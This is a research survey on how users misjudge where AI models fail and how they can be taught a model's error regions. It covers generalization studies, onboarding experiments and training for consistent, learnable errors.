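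Words that people missed were also harder for the models, but the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.42. Nearly every model missed certain very easy words. Players found "data" 91% of the time, while the models found it only 6% of the time. The models did about as badly on "papa", "momma" and "illicit".

Weak models inflate these figures. Thirty of the 39 combinations used Qwen3 models, the best of which found less than a quarter of the words. But even if the Qwen3 models had missed "data" every time, the other nine combinations would have had to miss it at least 73% of the time to produce the average. The human figures may somewhat overstate players' ability, because players could use hints.

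Tuck and Verma suggest that models overlook valid words whose letter patterns look improbable, such as those with doubled or repeated letters. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, users could learn the pattern, but they would not have guessed it from playing the game themselves. Both people and models found longer words harder. People were 1.3 times as likely to find a four-letter word as one with seven or more letters, while the ratio for models ranged from 1.5 to over 71. A player who expected models to miss more of the longer words would be right, but could badly underestimate the difference.

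In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) found no match between what people and language models found hard when scoring children's short written answers. Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which models scored answers to ten questions, and measured human difficulty by how far human scorers disagreed with one another. This disagreement did not predict how well the models' scores agreed with human ones, and some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for the models.

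With only ten questions, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. Scorers can also disagree because the marking guide is vague rather than because the question is difficult. A clearer pattern was that the models did worse on reading comprehension questions than on science questions. A teacher could remember that much more easily than a ranking of questions by difficulty.

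One measure of a task's difficulty for agents is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that the models of the time almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes and completed fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours. Task length therefore predicted success well at both extremes. Success declined gradually over the 60-fold range in between, where a user who knew only a task's length could not be sure of the outcome.

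### When rare errors on easy questions matter

The Dutch puzzles offer the best evidence that easy errors are becoming rare, but they still occur there 4.7% of the time, or about one time in 21. An answer with that chance of being wrong is good enough for most purposes. If checking only means giving up the benefit of a right answer, it is worthwhile when a wrong answer would do more than about 20 times as much harm as a right one would do good, as in some medical and legal decisions.

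Where most errors fall also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 90 of every 100 questions a user asks are as easy as the puzzles everybody solved, and 10 are as hard as those nobody solved. At Sol's error rates, the user would get about 4.2 wrong answers to easy questions and 2.8 to hard ones. A user who checked only the answers to hard questions would miss most of the errors, even though Sol is almost six times as likely to get a hard question wrong as an easy one.

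People who read the answers may catch many of these easy errors, as Papenmeier and colleagues' participants did, but software that passes answers on without review will not. Because the errors are rare, any pattern in them also takes longer to learn. A user who sees one easy error in 21 answers needs hundreds of answers to find out what the errors have in common.

On hard questions, assuming that models fail where people do now leads users to trust the strongest models too little. Sol solved about 31 of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved. A user who rejected all its answers to those puzzles would avoid about 12 errors but lose about 31 correct answers. Sol didn't fail more often than it succeeded in any group of puzzles in the study, so its results don't show a level of human difficulty at which a user could expect it to start failing.

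## How people extrapolate from a few observed answers

Users can't try every question, so they extrapolate from the answers they see and revise their first guess about where a model fails. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary maths, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these judgments the *human generalization function*. They write it as *b(x | x′, f)*, the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x′*.

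### When a better model does worse in use

A benchmark tests every model on the same questions. Users choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as

Σ *h(x | f)* · *t(x, f(x))*,

where *t* is 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *h(x | f)* is the share of the user's questions to the model that are *x*. Because *h* depends on the model, a model that is at least as good on every question can still do worse in use.

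In their example, two models can do all arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 60 questions on arithmetic, 25 on single-variable calculus and 15 on multivariable calculus. The user correctly decides that the weaker model can only do arithmetic. After seeing the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, the user assumes it can do all the maths. The table uses the payoffs of the Marvin game.

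| Model and how the user uses it | Questions asked | Right answers | Accuracy in use | Total earnings, cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, for arithmetic only | 60 | 60 | 100% | 240 |
| Stronger, for everything | 100 | 75 | 75% | −100 |
| Stronger, only where it succeeds | 75 | 75 | 100% | 300 |

On a benchmark of all 100 questions, the stronger model would score 75% and the weaker model 60%. But the stronger model is less accurate in use, because the user gives it 25 questions that it can't answer. Accuracy in use somewhat exaggerates the problem, since it doesn't reflect that the stronger model answers 15 more questions correctly. If a wrong answer cost less than 2.4 cents instead of 16, the user would earn more with the stronger model despite the mistaken belief.

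Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible for almost any such pair of models. The stronger model only has to get at least one question wrong, and the weaker model at least one right. If a user asks the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the stronger model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. The proof doesn't show how often real users choose questions this badly.

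Real users can face the same difficulty. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to measure how people generalize. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard.

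For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's beliefs about the other. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. The final dataset has 18,972 examples. At least eight people judged each of the 492 examples in the test set, and the majority response counted.

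In the survey, people were more likely to change their beliefs after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. BERT's predictions showed the same pattern. Across 10,000 random pairs, its average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high for random pairs, because the researchers had chosen many of BERT's training pairs as likely to change beliefs.

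Question difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would have little effect on people's confidence about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change it. One respondent explained a judgment by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

BERT predicted belief changes in the test set with an AUC of 0.81. A simple formula based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. People's generalizations therefore follow patterns that a program can partly learn from the text of the questions. But two-thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that the survey's prediction model ranked most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the 1% it ranked least likely. Pairs in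 between are harder to classify, so the AUC would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

### Whether stronger models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expected beliefs with the answers of eight language models. Let *y* be 1 if a model gets a question right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let *b* be the person's belief that it will be right. The *weighted generalized accuracy* of that belief is

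*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

High belief earns points when the model is right, as does low belief when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much more wrong answers count than right ones. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score from 0 to 1. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when the chance of success is at least α/(1 + α). In the Marvin game, where an error loses four times what a success earns, α would be 4 and the threshold 80%.

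The table gives the scores of four of the eight models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them where they fail.

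The evidence for this conclusion is weak. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013, and the scores come from 500 pairs of questions, with no margins of error. The researchers also used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing each model's answers, instead of asking them.

When the stakes are high, better models also tend to score lower, even if nobody is overconfident. Suppose users know that one model is right 80% of the time and another 40%, but can't tell which questions either will get wrong. They therefore give the first model an 80% chance of being right on every question and the second a 40% chance. At the 50% threshold, the better model scores 0.68 and the worse one 0.52, but at the 99% threshold, the better model scores 0.22 and the worse one 0.60.

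This happens because the score at 99% depends almost entirely on how little confidence people had in the model on the questions it got wrong, and people rightly have more confidence in the better model. Yet these users would not be harmed, because neither model reaches their threshold and they would use neither. Vafa and colleagues found a similar reversal with a second scoring formula, but that formula gives wrong answers the same extra weight.

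No rerun with newer models appears to have been published, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

A smaller test in the same paper gives more direct evidence that people misjudge language models. Respondents saw answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them, then predicted how the same person or model would do on another question. Their predictions were more accurate for people than for models, both when they were confident of success and when they expected failure. The human answers came from only 15 people.

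Such a mistake can be reasonable. Llama 2 70B correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. Respondents who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain these judgments by *human projection*, the tendency to assume that whatever makes a task hard for people also makes it hard for AI. In their model,

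perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty,

where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for complete projection. People also assume that an AI has a general level of ability within a subject, as a person does, and that its successes and failures reveal that level.

Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one would solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak one would solve 80% and 20%. Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs after the user sees one answer.

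| What the user sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Success on a hard problem | 75% | 50% |
| Success on an easy problem | 54% | 42% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 20% | 28% |

People raise their expectations of an AI most when it solves a hard problem and lower them most when it fails an easy one. This reasoning is sound if the problems that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. If the AI's success is unrelated to how hard a problem is for people, they can learn no more from its failure on an easy problem than from its failure on a hard one.

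Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average adult. Its success rate was about the same regardless of how hard people found a problem.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems, giving it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest and 65% for the hardest. They therefore overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Those asked about a randomly chosen person gave 85% and 30%. Expectations fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for people, but participants didn't necessarily project only half of the difficulty people face onto ChatGPT. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people expected nearly the same decline for people as participants expected for ChatGPT, so many may have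 imagined ChatGPT as a person who is good at maths.

Participants then saw one answer to a different problem and revised their beliefs about a hard problem. The fitted results imply that seeing a success on a hard problem raised their estimate of ChatGPT's performance by about 13 points more than seeing a success on an easy one, and that seeing a failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than seeing a failure on a hard one.

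Users know little about how an AI works, and treating it somewhat like a person gives them a quick way to learn, so Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error in itself. A user who made no assumptions would avoid some mistakes but would need to see many more answers. How much projection harms users also depends on the model. In the Dutch word puzzles of the previous section, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often where people failed, so projection would mislead its users less about where it fails.

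### All-or-nothing reliance

Projection can persist after many rounds of feedback. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, someone who projects completely never settles on using an AI for only the easy tasks or only the hard ones. If the AI beats people at one kind of task, this person concludes that it is more capable and must beat them at the other kind too. If it does worse than people at one kind, they stop using it for both.

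In an experiment, participants assigned 60 maths problems one at a time to either a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. A coloured border marked each problem as easy or hard. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. They would get 14.4 right answers on average by using the AI only for hard problems, 13.2 by using it for all of them, and 10.1 by never using it.

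Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others worked with the same AI presented as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the Morgan group used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was more common in the black-box group (73%) than in the Morgan group (55%).

These figures come from only 117 people. In a larger first sample of 309, participants shown the black box were also less likely to use the AI for everything, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Many in that sample had misjudged which problems people found hard, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The black-box presentation also lowered initial expectations, although its effect remained after the researchers accounted for this.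 Participants needed to know only the colour of the border to tell when to prefer the AI. Even with the border in plain view and 60 rounds of feedback, more than a quarter of each group chose wrongly.

### Errors that look strange

People also expect an AI's mistakes to seem reasonable by their own standards. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, matches each question to an answer that people have already checked. When it fails, it gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as a discussion of baby food brands, but it is a much more understandable mistake.

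Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot, and then two useless ones. One group saw useless answers that were understandable, and the other saw strange ones. Beliefs about Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more in the group that saw strange answers. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the group that saw strange answers used Dewey (about 6 people), compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15). Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange errors probably put some parents off a tool that would have helped them.

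Other experiments find smaller effects. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to mark every person near a railway track. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points. Missing someone easy to see lowered it by 12 points more, so most of the penalty was for missing a person at all, regardless of how visible they were.

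In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, errors on easy tasks lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did, but people's bids hardly differed between the two. The exception was people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After seeing five errors on easy tasks, they bid 9 cents less than people who followed the subject more closely and saw the same errors. People who know that AI can fail at simple tasks may infer less from seeing it happen. But the researchers found this difference in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

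### What more experience changes

Most studies of how people's beliefs about a model change with experience last only minutes, so they reveal little about people who have used one model for a long time. But they suggest that people form an overall impression of a system and are slow to separate its strengths from its weaknesses. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

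*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* measured how far people's impression of an AI assistant's accuracy carries over from one task to another. A simulated assistant was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer every time. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher.

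The study treats starting afresh with each task as the rational choice. But some carry-over is reasonable when the same system does all the tasks, and some people's general optimism may explain part of the link. The result seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that one answer rarely changes beliefs about an unrelated question. The difference may arise because ten rounds with feedback give people much more to generalize from than one answer does.

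Participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire began each task with higher expectations, so knowing more about AI did not make them more cautious.

What people hear about a model also continues to affect their impressions of it after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), some participants heard that a language model was a cutting-edge flagship, and others heard that the same model was older and weaker. Using it narrowed the gap between their impressions but didn't close it. Whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt while using it predicted how their impressions changed, but how well they did on the task with its help did not.

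## Teaching users the failure patterns of an existing model

Users who see only a few answers have to guess where a model fails. A developer can grade thousands of answers, look for what the wrong ones have in common, and tell users what it finds. This doesn't change the model, so its accuracy stays the same, and a hospital that bought its model could do it too. It also tests whether real models have error regions that users can learn. If nobody can find a pattern to teach, ordinary training probably doesn't produce one.

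A model is often hard to fix, but teaching users its failure patterns can help them in the meantime. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) cites interviews in which practitioners said that fixing one problem could make a model fail in unrelated ways. A fix may also need new data that is expensive or hard to find, such as recordings of less common accents.

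### From marked answers to lessons

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, researchers at the University of Utah divide the process into four stages:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
2. Find groups of questions with many errors and describe each group in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
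3. Turn each description into advice, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and let users practise applying it. This training is often called *onboarding*.
4. Test whether the users have improved.

They use two measures to decide which groups are worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group.

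Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 maths problems wrong. The table shows three groups of problems that a developer might teach users to recognise. The last column shows how much a user's total earnings would change under the Marvin game's payoffs if the user stopped accepting the model's answers in that group.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Change in earnings, cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
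| Word problems | 70 | 430 | 70% | 0.16 | −600 |
| Linear equations | 24 | 36 | 24% | 0.67 | +240 |
| Sums with mixed numbers | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4 | +60 |

A warning about word problems would cover most of the errors, but a user who followed it would lose too many right answers. The warning about mixed numbers is nearly always correct but rarely matters. The game's break-even error rate is 20%, which is an error ratio of 0.25 (one error for every four correct answers).

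### Whether real models have patterns worth teaching

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* looked for failure patterns in a strong question-answering model, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. The model failed to give the exact answer to 31% of 6,947 questions.

The model's performance barely varied with the topic, the length of the passages or the number of sentences needed to answer a question. It did worse on "why" questions, but these were rare. When the researchers grouped questions by the model's internal activity, one group had clearly worse results, but they could not see what its questions had in common. They used a simulated AI in their experiment partly because they had found only a few small error regions.

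The Utah researchers had more success with ready-made categories. MathCAMPS contains 4,900 school maths problems, each linked to one of 49 educational standards, such as adding fractions. The researchers counted a standard as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

GPT-4o had one such group, which contained 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 had five, which together contained 37.6%. Claude 3 Opus had four, and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku had seven each. A fixed threshold tends to produce this pattern because a more accurate model fails a third of the time in fewer groups. The count doesn't follow model strength exactly, though, since Sonnet had as many groups as Haiku.

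Teachable patterns exist, but on this test they cover a minority of the errors. A user who learned GPT-4o's one pattern and always avoided problems that fit it would still face 89% of its errors. A user of GPT-3.5 would have to remember five patterns and would still face 62%. The researchers also left out a standard with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis. Unless the marking was wrong, that standard would have been the most useful one to teach users about.

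The pattern can also be much simpler. On the maths part of MMLU, GPT-3.5 exceeded the threshold in all five subjects, so the rule "do not use it for maths" would cover every error there.

The threshold matters more with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning had an error ratio of 0.38 on the hardest of the Dutch word puzzles, which is below the Utah researchers' threshold for teachable but above the break-even point in the Marvin game.

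### Finding and describing patterns automatically

Most data has no ready-made categories, and a model's errors may not follow the categories that do exist. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces IntegrAI, which finds groups in the data and describes them.

IntegrAI converts each input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs lie close together. It then searches for compact regions where people would make fewer mistakes if they changed how they use the AI. The search requires data on how well people do without the AI and when they choose to rely on it. Some of the resulting lessons are to trust the AI more.

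Next, a language model writes a description of a region from 15 examples inside it and 5 outside. The program looks for an input outside the region that fits the description well and one inside that fits it badly, and the language model revises the description to account for both. For a region of empty highways at night, the first description included only the highway, the night and the weather. After two revisions, it also included the lack of congestion.

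To check the search, Mozannar and colleagues simulated AIs and people with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that does badly on highway images. They scored how well IntegrAI's regions matched the true regions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. IntegrAI scored 0.02 on road images, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on MMLU questions. Three other methods scored no higher than 0.11 on any dataset.

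*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* tests the descriptions instead. A language model rated how well they matched the known error-prone categories, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its ratings were close to a human judge's. IntegrAI's descriptions averaged between 2.4 and 3.3, depending on the model and the data. Those from a much simpler method, which gives GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asks what they have in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5.

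Descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. For example, IntegrAI described abstract algebra questions as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning". No method produced a good description of the virology questions. Having fewer patterns to find did not help, since the simple method averaged only 3 on GPT-4o's single pattern.

These ratings measure only whether the known patterns appear among the descriptions, so a method could produce false patterns without losing points. Users who learned those false patterns would reject good answers.

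### Lessons about an AI with a simple error region

The experiment in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* used a simulated AI with built-in failure patterns, so the researchers did not have to find them. The AI answered HotpotQA questions on 11 topics, such as plants, films and soccer, and was either always right or always wrong on each topic. The researchers recruited 50 Mechanical Turk workers for each condition.

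Workers in the main condition went through nine teaching examples. For each one, they answered the question or left it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Two further examples and a list of typical words helped them see how widely the lesson applied. They then wrote the lesson in their own words, and their notes stayed on the screen during a test of 15 new questions.

The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. Taught workers averaged 58.2 and untaught workers 57.6. But only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the lessons may have made up for the taught workers' disadvantage.

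Half of the taught workers wrote accurate lessons, for example that the AI was bad at questions about plants. Of the others, 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about something other than the topic, and 11 wrote irrelevant ones. Workers with accurate lessons scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5. The lessons may not have caused this difference, because careful readers would probably both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

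Even the workers with accurate lessons chose when to use the AI only slightly better than chance, although the error region was as clean as possible and the rules were on the screen. They averaged 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, and would have averaged 46.7 if they had left every question to it. If they had used the AI only on topics where it was always right, they would have scored 100 on those questions.

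### Lessons about real models

Mozannar and colleagues taught people about two real models. One detected traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, and the other, GPT-3.5, answered MMLU questions with a one-sentence explanation. In each lesson, participants tried an example and learned whether they and the model were right. They then saw a description of the region, advice on whether to use the model there, and more examples. Later, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The table shows the accuracy of the final decisions.

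| Condition | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with model, advice on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with model, lessons and advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Each condition had 50 participants, who each judged 20 images. Adding on-screen advice to the lessons gave no further benefit.

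It is less clear whether people learned an error region. One of the descriptions they studied was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Several of the other nine were nearly as vague. Another group saw no descriptions but practised with feedback on examples from regions found by a different method, and reached 80.4%. The group with full lessons scored 2.2 points higher, a difference within the margin of error. Practice and feedback may therefore explain much of the gain.

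All participants, including those without lessons, saw a card with a clearer pattern. The model was 90% accurate on images with more than five traffic lights, 86% on images with none and 62% on images with one to four. But users could not apply this pattern directly, because their task was to decide whether the image contained a traffic light. Users can learn an error region only if it depends on something they can see before they know the answer.

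On MMLU, the lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which already helped people spot some errors. The model was also 20 points more accurate than the participants, so they had little to gain by overriding it. Advice without lessons lowered accuracy by 5 points, but this was not significant after correction (p = 0.10).

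### Testing what users have learned

The Utah researchers argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because users get no credit for foreseeing errors they cannot correct. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, they reuse the MMLU questions and IntegrAI's descriptions but ask participants only whether they would use the AI for each question, would not, or are uncertain. Twenty participants judged 20 questions, learned the descriptions, and judged the same questions again.

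Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average gain was large compared with the differences between participants (d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). On a scale from 0 to 1, participants without graduate training in computer science gained an average of 0.20, and the others gained 0.11.

The study had no control group, so some of this gain could have come from seeing the questions a second time rather than from learning where the model fails. The participants were language-processing doctoral students and their friends. The researchers had first tried paid online workers, but in a pilot they trusted only two of six to have understood the task.

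A bigger problem is that five of the 20 questions apparently matched none of the descriptions. Participants got these right by recognizing that no description applied, which they could hardly do before seeing any. Their accuracy on these questions rose from 0 to 0.63. That increase alone would raise the average score by about 0.16, which could be most or all of the overall gain.

The results by subject give better evidence that people learned something, and that they also drew wrong conclusions.

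| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The descriptions mentioned almost all the subjects on which participants improved and none of the four on which they got worse. Participants had learned that the model does well on sociology, and they seem to have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They predicted failure on questions about moral scenarios 16 times before teaching and 3 times afterwards. The warning about maths also seems to have made them too suspicious of the model on statistics and machine learning.

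These are over-generalized mental models like the ones in the Marvin game, but here the teaching produced them. A description in words has no exact boundary, so users have to decide how far it extends. Examples just outside the region or a list of similar subjects that the lesson does not cover might help. The counts are small, however, with only about 25 answers on moral scenarios in each round.

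### Descriptions on the screen

Cabrera and colleagues showed participants *behavior descriptions*, short statements of how an AI performs on a particular kind of input, whenever such an input appeared. For example, a participant might read that the model confuses two types of image 80% of the time. Participants therefore didn't have to remember a pattern or decide where it applied.

The 225 participants each classified 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. Some worked alone, some with a simulated AI, and some with both the AI and the descriptions. The AI was 95% accurate on 20 of the items, 40% accurate on five and 20% accurate on the other five. The descriptions covered the two groups of five.

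On the review and bird tasks, people who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. They were not more accurate on the satellite image task, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. The descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task compared with having the AI without them. However, each group had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

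The description helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People using the AI without it did worse on these than people working alone, because they followed the AI's mistakes. The description removed this harm. People could tell the woodpeckers apart themselves and only needed a reason to trust their own judgment.

In the review task, people had to decide whether each review was genuine or fake. The descriptions did not significantly improve their accuracy on the reviews where the AI was weak, even though people could have been right on 70% of those by always reversing the AI's answer. People without the AI were right on only 56% of all reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions did not give people enough to act on. An instruction such as "Choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than an accuracy figure.

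Most of the improvement on reviews came from the 20 items without descriptions. People seemed to rely on the AI more on these items, as they should have, after seeing warnings on others. But the paper does not report a significant difference on these items between people who saw descriptions and people who had only the AI.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users can also look for a model's failure pattern themselves before it is deployed. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a model that flags toxic comments. In *conditional delegation*, people write rules for when to trust a model, and the model acts only where a rule applies. The rules in this study were keywords, and the system reported a comment if it contained one of them and the model judged it toxic.

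The 240 crowdworkers searched for words, read the matching comments and, in most conditions, saw the model's output for each one. They did not see correct answers, so they had to decide for themselves whether the model was right. Each wrote at least ten rules. A comparison group wrote keyword filters, which report every comment that contains a given word.

Half of the workers used Wikipedia comments, the kind the model was trained on, and half used Reddit comments. On both, a larger share of the reported comments were truly toxic with the workers' rules than with the model alone. But the combined system may not have caught more toxic comments, because it ignored every comment without a keyword.

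On Wikipedia, the rules also beat the ordinary filters. One of the most productive keywords was "you", which would be useless as a filter but worked here because the model usually distinguished attacks on someone from ordinary remarks to them. On Reddit, where the model was much weaker, using it gave no advantage over the filters.

Some workers also saw which words the model relied on most. This helped them write rules faster but not better, and on Reddit their rules did worse than the filters. Lai and colleagues suspect that seeing these words led workers to choose common swear words, which people on Reddit often use without attacking anyone.

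## Training open-ended language models towards learnable error regions

Teaching users can only cover patterns that a model's errors already have, so a developer may want to train a language model so that its errors follow clearer patterns. The complexity penalty for classifiers is hard to apply to language models because it needs a fixed list of features for writing rules, a right-or-wrong mark for every output, and a model that succeeds or fails consistently on the same input. Language models accept any text, many of their answers have no single correct version, and their success can depend on wording or chance. Users and models also keep changing.

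Five training signals might overcome some of these obstacles. Researchers have tried two of them, which are rewarding consistent answers to paraphrased questions and rewarding explanations that help predict other answers. There appear to be no published experiments on the other three, which are adding difficulty concordance to the loss, training a model jointly with an assessor, and rewarding a model for matching users' beliefs.

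### Errors that vary between attempts

If a model gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, no description of the question can tell users which will happen. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its average answer is right and all the error is scatter.

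The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent when a model reasoned longer or took more actions. Questions that lead to longer reasoning or more actions tend to be harder, but the pattern also appeared within the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

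Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones.

Incoherent errors are sometimes easy to foresee. By the squared-error version of the measure, a model that always fails a four-option question has an incoherence of 0 if it picks the same wrong option every time, and one third if it spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options. Users can foresee the failure equally well in both cases. A model that guessed at random on law questions and got everything else right would have an incoherence of one half, but users could easily learn not to trust it on law.

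Combining several attempts removes some of the randomness in a model's answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. If a model is right on 70% of independent attempts at a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of 11 attempts is right 92% of the time. If it is right on 30% of attempts, the vote is right only 8% of the time. Voting makes the model's success or failure more consistent on most questions, which gives users a clearer boundary between the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong. But 11 attempts take 11 times as much compute, and an agent often can't repeat an action that has already changed something.

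### Errors that depend on the wording

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on 541 groups of ten similar requests. Each group had an original request, three rephrasings, three versions with an extra requirement, and three with a slightly different requirement or task. A program could check whether each answer met the requirements, such as writing at least 400 words. A model passed a group only if it succeeded on all ten requests.

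GPT-5 succeeded on 95.9% of the original requests but passed only 78.4% of the groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 61.6% and 27.9%. In a smaller test with Qwen3-8B, raising a word limit from 600 to 610 made many requests fail.

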